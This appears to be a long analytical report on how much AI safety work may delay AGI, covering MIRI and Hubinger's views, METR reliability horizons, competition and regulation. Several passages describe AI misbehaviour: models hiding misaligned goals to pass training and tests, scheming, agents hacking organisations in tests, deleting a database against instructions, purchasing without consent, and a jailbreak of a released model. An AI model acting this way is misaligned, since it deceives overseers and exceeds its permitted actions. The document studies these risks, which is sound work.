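The halt would start before any system could automate AI research, so it would delay the creation of AGI as well as its deployment. Waiting for approval of a finished model would delay only deployment. After the halt, the wait between training a human-level system and deploying it might be short, because researchers would already have done much of the safety work.

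Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement. They also think a country would gain little by stopping alone, and estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months after the United States paused. In May 2026, MIRI repeated its position that catastrophe was the most likely result of building a superintelligence with present methods (MIRI, 2026).

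### Hubinger's middle position

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be. Toward the easier end, alignment is like the steam engine, which inventors improved by tinkering before anyone had a good theory of heat. Further up the scale, it is like the Apollo programme, and further still, like solving P versus NP, a mathematical question that has been open for more than 50 years.

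Hubinger thinks developers can train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, a task he puts at the steam-engine level of difficulty or below. But he thinks the whole safety problem could well be as hard as Apollo, and that developers have little evidence to rule this out. He somewhat doubts it is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could come close.

One reason for his concern is that when models start to do work their overseers can't follow, the overseers will no longer have a reliable way to tell good behaviour from bad, and so won't know what to correct. At present, people can still check what models do. They may need AI help to read a long record of a model's work, but nothing in it is beyond human understanding.

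Hubinger also worries that a model may behave well in training for the wrong reasons and then behave badly elsewhere. In early 2024 he estimated how likely each of three causes of this was to be catastrophic, and in 2025 he reviewed what had happened since.

| Possible cause | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 | His view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | Looks less likely; he lowered the estimate to 1–5% |
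| Later training brings out a misaligned character from the many a model can imitate | 10–15% | This has happened, but so far such characters have been easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world produces an agent with its own long-term goals | 20–25% | Still his greatest concern, and largely untested |

The last cause in the table could arise, for example, from training an AI to run a company. The training would reward the AI for gaining money and influence, and might produce an agent that wanted these for its own purposes. The agent would then have a reason to behave well during training, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change its goals. Further training would not correct those goals, because the agent would already be scoring well. Hubinger thought in 2025 that developers had done little such training but were clearly moving towards it.

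Hubinger does not say how long the remaining work will take. He wants researchers to study "model organisms", models deliberately made misaligned, to learn which training methods work before they need them. He also hopes that tools for examining a model's internals will let developers keep finding and fixing faults after its behaviour stops being a reliable guide. If this succeeds, experiments could replace some of the theory that MIRI thinks is necessary, and the delay could be much shorter than decades.

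He was still worried in September 2026. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but described the risk from existing models as low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'*.

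### The evidence from today's models

Today's language models cast some doubt on the idea that a highly capable system will pursue a goal relentlessly. MIRI illustrates the idea with the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. Language models can write software and answer difficult questions without showing any similar long-term aim. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* therefore disputes Hubinger's claim that there is little evidence about the hard parts of alignment. They argue that pre-training makes models mostly harmless, and that later training is probably too weak to change this.

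MIRI replies that chatbots seem to lack goals because they are bad at long projects, and that they will become more persistent as they improve. It cites OpenAI's o1, which plans for longer and is more tenacious than earlier models. More recent models can do much longer tasks, and some have gone well beyond what their developers wanted, as when Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests. This supports MIRI's prediction about persistence, but it is weaker evidence that models will develop goals of their own, because a model can cause this kind of harm by pursuing an assigned task too far.

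Language models have also made less pressing the older worry that developers would have to write down every human value in code, because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing learns a good deal about what people want. MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without caring about ethics, and that the more basic difficulty is giving it any chosen goal at all.

Other parts of the argument remain untested. No current model has had a realistic chance of taking control of the world, and people can still understand most of what models do. Good behaviour so far is therefore weak evidence that alignment will hold when either condition changes.

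MIRI also argues that a misaligned superintelligence would behave well until it had a chance to seize power. How much this weakens good behaviour as evidence of alignment depends on how well a model can hide its aims. If an aligned model passes a safety test 95% of the time and a misaligned one passes 50% of the time, a pass nearly doubles the odds that the model is aligned, but if the misaligned model can also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Hubinger says that the misaligned characters found so far have been bad at hiding, so good behaviour in today's models is still some evidence of alignment. That evidence will weaken as models get better at recognising tests.

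This answer makes it hard to see what could change MIRI's mind. If MIRI expects both aligned and misaligned systems to behave well, even a long record of good behaviour should not reassure it much. It would need other evidence, such as a theory that made successful predictions or a reliable way to read a system's goals from its internal workings. Scher and colleagues ask for a record of solved alignment problems and agreement among experts, but they do not say how the experts would know that a method worked on a superintelligence.

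None of these writers derives the length of the delay from data. Yudkowsky bases his 50% on comparisons with other projects, without measuring how much longer those projects took. Soares made up his 25 years as an illustration, though he says even that feels fast to him. MIRI's reference to generations reflects its judgement of how hard the problem is. Scher and colleagues propose a halt of decades partly as a precaution, since leaders could end it early if alignment proved easier than expected. Hubinger gives probabilities of catastrophe but no dates. Even among people who take the difficulty seriously, estimates range from Yudkowsky's minimum delay of six months on a one-year project to longer than one researcher's career.

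## The view that reliability is the slowest part

A perfectly aligned system can still make too many mistakes to be worth deploying. Some people expect ordinary errors, rather than hostile goals, to hold back a human-level system the longest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives recent examples of such errors. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice. Disobeying instructions, as Replit's assistant did, is close to an alignment failure, but none of the three cases needs a hostile goal to explain it. The paper also cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

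### The march of nines

Engineers count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, described progress as a "march of nines" and argued that every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he thought his team at Tesla had gone through two or three nines in about five years.

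This explains why an impressive demonstration can come long before a dependable product. Out of 1,000 attempts, the first nine of reliability (90%) removes 900 failures, the second (99%) removes 90, and the third (99.9%) removes nine. If all three take equal work, progress seems to slow even though the team is working as well as before. The remaining faults are also harder to find, because a fault that appears once in 1,000 attempts takes about ten times as much testing to observe as one that appears once in 100.

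On this view, the delay is the number of missing nines multiplied by the time each one takes. Karpathy's recollection implies 20 to 30 months per nine. If a system fails at a job one time in ten and its customers can accept one failure in a thousand, it is two nines short and would need three to five years at Tesla's pace. But the estimate relies on Karpathy's memory of one project, and he was unsure whether it had gained two nines or three.

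Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also worked on the Rabanser study, expect an even slower process. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed the economy. In slides with the same title, Narayanan treats inventing a method, building products with it and spreading those products as separate stages, and he stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product. According to a profile in Prospect, the two expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly because of safety. They have studied hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and found that these often fail in critical real-world use.

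Only part of those decades would be a safety delay. A hospital may wait years for evidence about a product that has long been on sale. That wait matters as much as the developer's when predicting how soon AI will change medicine, but it hardly affects a forecast of first release.

### How far driverless cars are a guide

Driverless cars are the usual example of this kind of delay. They have taken far longer than people expected because, as Prospect reports, so many unusual situations arise on the road. Each is rare, but there are so many that a car regularly encounters one its developers didn't prepare for. An AI agent working inside a company faces a similar problem. It may handle a standard request well, then encounter a database with renamed fields, a customer who phrases things oddly, or conflicting instructions.

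Self-driving cars, however, are unusual in how little use they are when unreliable. A driver who must be ready to take over at any moment has to keep watching the road and saves almost no time. The driver also has only seconds to notice a mistake, and a crash can't be undone. A self-driving car therefore needs nearly all of its nines of reliability before it is really valuable.

Much office work doesn't require an AI system to be as reliable, because a person can check the results. Suppose a system does an hour-long task correctly 80% of the time, and checking the result takes a person six minutes. One time in five, the person also has to spend an hour redoing the task, so they spend an average of 18 minutes per task instead of 60. If the checks catch 95% of the failures, only 1% of the finished work is wrong, so the developer doesn't have to wait until the system is 99% reliable on its own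 before deploying it.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular in this way despite their faults. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025, but two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Two months is far too short to add several nines of reliability at Tesla's pace, so the agents evidently became very useful without them.

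The comparison with cars works better when nobody checks the output, or when checking takes as long as the work, as it can with a legal opinion or a research plan. So the reliability view is most convincing as a forecast about unsupervised work. A human-level system could be widely available as an assistant years before anyone lets it run a hospital ward or a payment system alone.

### The half-life model

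METR's time horizons give a way to put numbers on the missing nines. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for converting this into other success rates. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of success then falls with task length in the same way as a radioactive sample decays:

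chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which is effectively the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One would expect this if a long task is a series of small steps, the agent must get every step right, and it rarely recovers from a mistake.

Turning the formula around gives the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate p:

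horizon at p = h × log₂(1/p)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon is about 5.2 hours, the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1.4 minutes. So a system that can complete skilled tasks that take a person two days, half the time, might be dependable enough for a bank or hospital only on jobs that take a person a minute or two.

Ord thought the formula fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Other tests also give it some support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 agent runs to compare three possible shapes for the fall in success as tasks got longer. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best match was a geometric decline, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same fraction. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying almost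 perfect up to a certain length and then failing. A developer who tests only shorter tasks could easily miss that failure.

People's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's original data, human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. Ord's formula would then predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes, although Ord warns that averaging over people of different ability would produce a similar pattern.

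Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis, which fits a Weibull curve to METR's data. This adds a second number, k, for how the risk of failure changes during a task. A value of 1 gives Ord's original formula, and a lower value means the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at roughly 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If he is right, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts but worse on short ones, and the task lengths at which they reach a 99% success rate are probably even shorter.

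### What the gap between 50% and 80% implies

METR has measured horizons at 80% as well as 50%, and the results fit this correction. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain News, and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, so the measured figure is about 40% lower. The gap is larger if the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours.

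The table shows how much this matters at higher success rates. It compares the half-life model with the log-logistic curve that METR uses and a Weibull curve, both drawn through the measured 80% figure and a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Half-life model | METR's type of curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
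| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 1.4 min | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Growth in the 50% horizon needed for one more nine | 10-fold | 15-fold | 28-fold |

The lower rows are estimates that depend on the choice of curve, not measurements. Ord notes that when researchers fit both kinds of curve to the full data, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the other curve's, and there isn't enough evidence in the data to tell which is right. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

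Even the 80% figure depends on METR's method. METR derives both the 50% and 80% horizons from a single curve fitted to all of a model's results (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten that curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. In a March research note, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. A correction that large would remove the whole shortfall for Mythos Preview.

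The measurements are also noisy. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used.

A model can also be reliable on some tasks even when its average success rate is middling. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that learned which jobs GPT-5 always succeeds on could depend on it for those, despite an average near 50%. The figures in the table would be much too pessimistic for that company.

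*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) studies this pattern using repeated runs of the same task. If each task had its own constant failure rate, four successes in a row on one task would be as likely as one success on a task four times as long, so the horizon for four straight successes would be a quarter of the usual one. In measurements Zhao cites, it is more than two-fifths, so repeated runs of a task have the same outcome more often than the constant-rate model predicts.

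Zhao also challenges Hamilton's conclusion that the risk of failure falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. The repeated runs showed no clear sign of a falling risk for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise, as it might if early mistakes compound, but this result rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. It remains unclear whether long tasks fail because small errors pile up or because some tasks contain a part that the model can't do. Better error-correction would help a developer add the next nine in the first case, but the second would require new abilities.

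### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability has kept up with accuracy. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

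Their 12 measures fall into four groups, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | How the team tested it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the steps taken and the cost |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time |
| Predictability | Asked each agent how confident it was and compared the answer with its results |
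| Safety | Used a language model to look for broken rules and judge the harm |

The overall reliability score, which averages the first three groups, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The team left safety out of the average because a good typical score could hide a rare disaster.

Agents often failed to repeat a success on the same task, and many still did worse when an instruction was reworded, although most coped well with broken tools. The stated confidence of recent models was closer to their real success rate. But on GAIA, they were no better than earlier ones at giving lower confidence to the tasks they failed, and some of the newest were worse. This is a serious weakness for supervised use. If an agent could identify its likely failures, people would need to check only those.

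Recent models also broke fewer rules. Their most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare.

The gap between accuracy and reliability is partly a product of the definitions, however. The team's main measure of consistency averages this quantity over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed:

consistency on a task = (2p − 1)²

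An agent gets a consistency score of 1 on a task if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five. If a new model goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five, users will consider it more dependable, yet its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy, which helps explain why small models often match or beat large ones on consistency. Customers mostly care about reliability and accuracy together, and the combination has improved more than the overall score suggests.

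The study is still good evidence that accuracy does not automatically bring dependability, since leading models are accurate enough for their remaining inconsistency to matter. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap between the two, because it covers only two sets of tasks and tests each model in only one agent setup per set.

### How quickly further nines could arrive

The main reply to the reliability view is that horizons have grown exponentially at every success rate measured so far. In METR's first study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR expects the horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, each nine of reliability will take a roughly constant time, as Karpathy says, but that time could be much shorter than it was at Tesla.

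Ord calculated in 2025 that with a doubling time of seven months, each nine after the first would take about two years, which is close to Tesla's pace. More recent estimates put the doubling time nearer four months. At that rate, a nine takes about 13 months on the half-life model, 16 on METR's type of curve and 19 on the Weibull curve. The successors of a model with Mythos Preview's horizons in May 2026 would then reach 99% success on eight-hour tasks between early and late 2028, depending on the curve. If the doubling time went back to seven months, they would get there between mid-2029 and the end of 2030.

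Some of the remaining improvement in reliability may be easier than these figures suggest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A model that becomes reliable on the shorter tasks should therefore soon become reliable on the longer ones. Developers could also train for reliability more directly. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have already done this for calibration and rule-following, the areas that improved most.

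But no one has checked the trend at 99%. METR says that measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the results. The close match between the 50% and 80% trends is limited evidence about the trend at 99%, because both come from the same fitted curve for each model.

A model might also have a small failure rate that does not depend on the length of the task. METR tried a version of its curve in which every model fails at least 0.5% of the time, even on trivial work. A real model like that could reach 99% reliability on some tasks but never 99.9% on any, however long its 50% horizon became. METR took the idea from research on people, who seem to fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Organisations depend on people anyway because colleagues and procedures catch many of the errors, and they could use similar checks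 on AI systems.

The trend may not carry over to messier work either. METR's tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and very few penalised a single mistake, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

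OpenAI's internal figures suggest slower progress on real work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If progress on real work continues at that slower rate, each nine will take longer than the 13 to 19 months calculated above. But at a four-month doubling time, June to October covers only one doubling, so the figures are only early evidence of a slower trend.

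## The view that developers will deploy before the work is done

Some people think the length of the safety work will have little effect on the date of deployment. They may well agree that alignment is hard and that a badly aligned system could be catastrophic. But they expect competition to push developers into deploying with the work unfinished. As a formula:

safety delay = the smaller of (time the work takes) and (time the developer will wait)

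If a developer will wait at most three months, the delay is three months whether the safety work takes one year or thirty. Harder safety problems then make deployment more dangerous but don't delay it further.

### How long a developer can afford to wait

A developer's lead time over its nearest rival is how long it can wait before that rival overtakes it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei also writes that these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

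*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months. But it estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped. Much of China's progress comes from using algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one), so Chinese developers would have less to copy.

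| Who waits | Who keeps going | Time before the others catch up |
|---|---|---|
| One US company | Other US companies | Rarely more than a few months (Amodei) |
| All US companies | Chinese companies | Rarely more than 6–12 months (Amodei); about a year if the US halted (AI Futures Project) |
| US and Chinese companies | Much weaker developers | Years, possibly decades (AI Futures Project) |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He thought that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. No single company has a lead that long. The American companies together might manage the first year, but only if all of them took part.

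A company that waits alone risks losing customers as well as its technical lead. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look careful while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave for a more capable model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a large part of its several-month lead by holding back the model Mythos from February to June.

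Rivals kept releasing models during Anthropic's latest delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan blog post hostile to Amodei's proposals, the model scored within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while training of its next base model was on hold.

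These releases are only modest evidence about how rivals respond when a competitor slows down, because their developers must have started work on the models well before November and might have released them on the same dates anyway. But the releases show how much can happen in six weeks, and that a company can postpone one stage of its work and still release its products on time.

But a short lead may not be a good reason to hurry. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from being able to protect their models from a determined state. If a Chinese group can steal a new model soon after an American company trains it, the company gains little by racing ahead. Slowing down while it improves its security could give it a larger lead over China later, when the models matter more. thezvi also thinks America's advantage is bigger than Amodei allows, because matching the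 best American models is easier than going far beyond them.

### Why proof of safety may not arrive in time

A company could in principle promise not to use a dangerous system until it had a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A strict version might require a total chance of less than 0.25% that the company's systems ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. One detailed estimate from 2025 puts the leading companies' chance of meeting that standard below 20% if they build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work within four years. Such a system would be more capable than AGI as defined here.

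Security is one reason for the low estimate. The company would probably have to protect its weights from the best-resourced hackers of the most capable states. Few people think any company could do that within four years without making its own researchers far less productive.

The company would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while it pursues other aims. Suppose all the tests and experiments look reassuring and bring the estimated chance of scheming down to 3%. If scheming would lead to disaster, the company would still have to reduce the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. It could do some of this by restricting and monitoring the model so closely that even a scheming one could do little damage. But even a tenfold reduction might not be feasible without restrictions so burdensome that less careful rivals would overtake the company.

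Help from earlier AI systems might not close the gap either. Optimistically, the company might have one year with AI that triples the pace of research and another with AI that multiplies it by ten, and lose half the benefit to obstacles. It would then gain roughly six extra years' worth of safety research. Most of that would come from the more capable AI, which might be scheming, so the company would first need good reason to believe that this AI isn't sabotaging the work.

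If this is right, waiting for a strict safety case would take many years, and a company that waited alone would drop out of the race. Its leaders might also think that waiting would be bad for the world, because a careful company at the frontier can use its models to study the dangers and defend against other people's systems, and it loses that ability if it stops. But leaders at less careful companies can justify going ahead with the same argument, so all of the companies end up doing so.

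The argument allows that some things would make a company stop. For example, if a developer caught a model trying to escape and had no plausible way to fix it, its leaders might conclude that disaster was more likely than not. Several companies might then pause and take their evidence to governments. But if companies estimated the risk of disaster at 5% a year, most would probably carry on.

Part of the case is out of date. In 2025, few AI companies had said publicly that slowing down for safety might ever be a good idea. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. The two companies also held back some releases and paused some work, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports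 that "neither is stopping". Companies are evidently willing to accept delays of weeks or months for safety, but none has yet shown that it would accept a delay of years.

### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic's main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how competition can weaken a promise to wait. Anthropic described the first version, of September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. By October 2024, the policy also let Anthropic relax its requirements if another developer went ahead without adequate safeguards.

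Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It announced the change during a dispute with the US Department of Defense that threatened a $200 million contract. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a source who said the timing was unrelated.

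The new policy nearly matches the formula at the start of this section, with the company's lead time as the limit on how long it will wait. If US companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic will rarely have a lead it considers significant. It could still choose to pause without one, and its decision to postpone pre-training shows that it sometimes accepts delays the policy does not require. But forecasters can no longer treat the policy as a promise to finish the safety work first.

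Other promises from developers have similar conditions. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. In November, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to commit to the same. OpenAI did not say at what level of ability it would stop or who would enforce the commitment.

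A conditional promise can still be useful. If several companies make the same promise and can check that the others are keeping it, they can all slow down without falling behind. Companies cannot easily arrange this by themselves. Amodei says some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

Public statements may also exaggerate how long companies would wait. An employee who admitted that their company would accept only a few weeks' delay would make it look reckless. People outside the industry who want more caution also have a reason not to plan openly for such short delays, since doing so might make them seem acceptable.

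### A model can work inside the company while the public waits

Holding a model back from customers does not have to slow AI research, because the developer can still use the model internally. By Anthropic's own measure, cited by Tech Trenches, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January, starts using it for research in February, and releases it the following January. If the model doubles the speed of research, the company makes almost two years' worth of progress in that year. The public sees a one-year delay, but the next generation arrives sooner than it would have without the model. By then the company may prefer to release the successor instead of the first model.

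Money limits this strategy, because a model that only employees can use brings in no revenue while the company pays for an enormous amount of computing power. An unreleased model also does nothing for most of the economy. The internal route therefore matters most for predicting when the next generation of AI will arrive, and much less for predicting when hospitals or law firms will use the current one.

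Several people have also proposed making developers wait before internal use. Amodei wants a law that would, for an initial period, stop a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he proposes 60 to 90 days, over four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. A qualified government agency could extend the period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting with a shorter wait that would cover almost every internal use. The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait.

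| Proposal | Length of wait | What the developer may not do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's present practice | 14 days | Use the new model to make future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | Use the new model to make future models more capable |
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the new model internally for anything except safety testing |
| AI Futures Project | About 9 months | Use the new model in AI research, ideally with exceptions for safety work |

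For a company that builds a new generation every six months, 14 days is about 8% of the cycle, while 60 to 90 days is a third to a half. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Under the nine-month rule, the company might release a model to the public before its own researchers could use it, which would reverse the usual order. Outsiders could then find the model's faults before the company used it to build anything else.

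These rules would be hard to enforce. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic is known to check its 14 days, and that the company itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, which a regulator would struggle to separate. annawang proposes forbidding nearly all use during the wait and marking the start of the period with a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. The developer would send the hash to an auditor, so it could not later pass off a different model as the one it had tested. annawang would let developers continue training during the wait, fearing that a ban would lead them to submit fewer versions for testing.

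### What could force developers to wait

So far the developer has decided how long to wait, but others may take that decision away from it. Governments paid little attention to covid in early 2020, then ordered lockdowns within weeks. People might react just as suddenly to AI once they saw how capable it was. A company that admitted its system had a 10% chance of destroying humanity would surely face opposition from its board, its employees, the press and the government, and it might still face opposition if it said the system was "probably safe".

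If society did react this way, competition would start to favour safety. A developer with a convincing method of alignment could deploy its system while its rivals waited for permission, so developers would race to find such a method. Even a bank or hospital that isn't worried about extinction has good reason to refuse a system whose maker can't show that it will obey the law.

Public concern grew in 2026, which fits this prediction, but the lockdown comparison has a weakness. Everyone could see the death toll from covid rising, whereas outsiders may not see the dangers of an AI model that only its developer uses. People might also disagree about whether a system is dangerous until it causes serious harm. Public pressure is therefore more likely to delay a general release than the first internal use.

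Courts could make developers more cautious by holding them liable for damage. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every safety regulation. He and thezvi agree that liability alone isn't enough. Courts usually act after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The threat of a lawsuit should therefore do more to prevent ordinary accidents than to prevent rare disasters.

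A government can act much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). The next day, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 12 June, the White House used its national security powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees and that the company had to switch off both models for all customers worldwide.

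The government acted because of a published technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, known weaknesses. The episode shows that the United States can halt a major model within days without a new AI law. It is weaker evidence that the government would make a company finish its safety work before using a model, because officials stepped in only after the release and focused on who had access.

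The European Union has more formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the AI Act to make developers of general-purpose models restrict sales of a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. This could delay a launch in a very large market. But a developer could release the model elsewhere first, and the power would do little to stop it from using the model for research in the United States.

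The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies signed voluntarily, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord may lead companies to notice problems earlier, but it gives no regulator the power to make them delay deployment.

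Amodei's plan would go much further, since a government body could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Every leading American company would face the same wait, so none would lose ground to another by obeying the law, but Chinese companies would not have to wait. If American companies produced two generations of models a year and lost the full 60 to 90 days on each, they would fall behind their former schedule by four to six months a year, and a six-month lead over China would disappear in 12 to 18 months. In practice the lead would last longer, because research would continue during each wait and Chinese developers would have less to copy.

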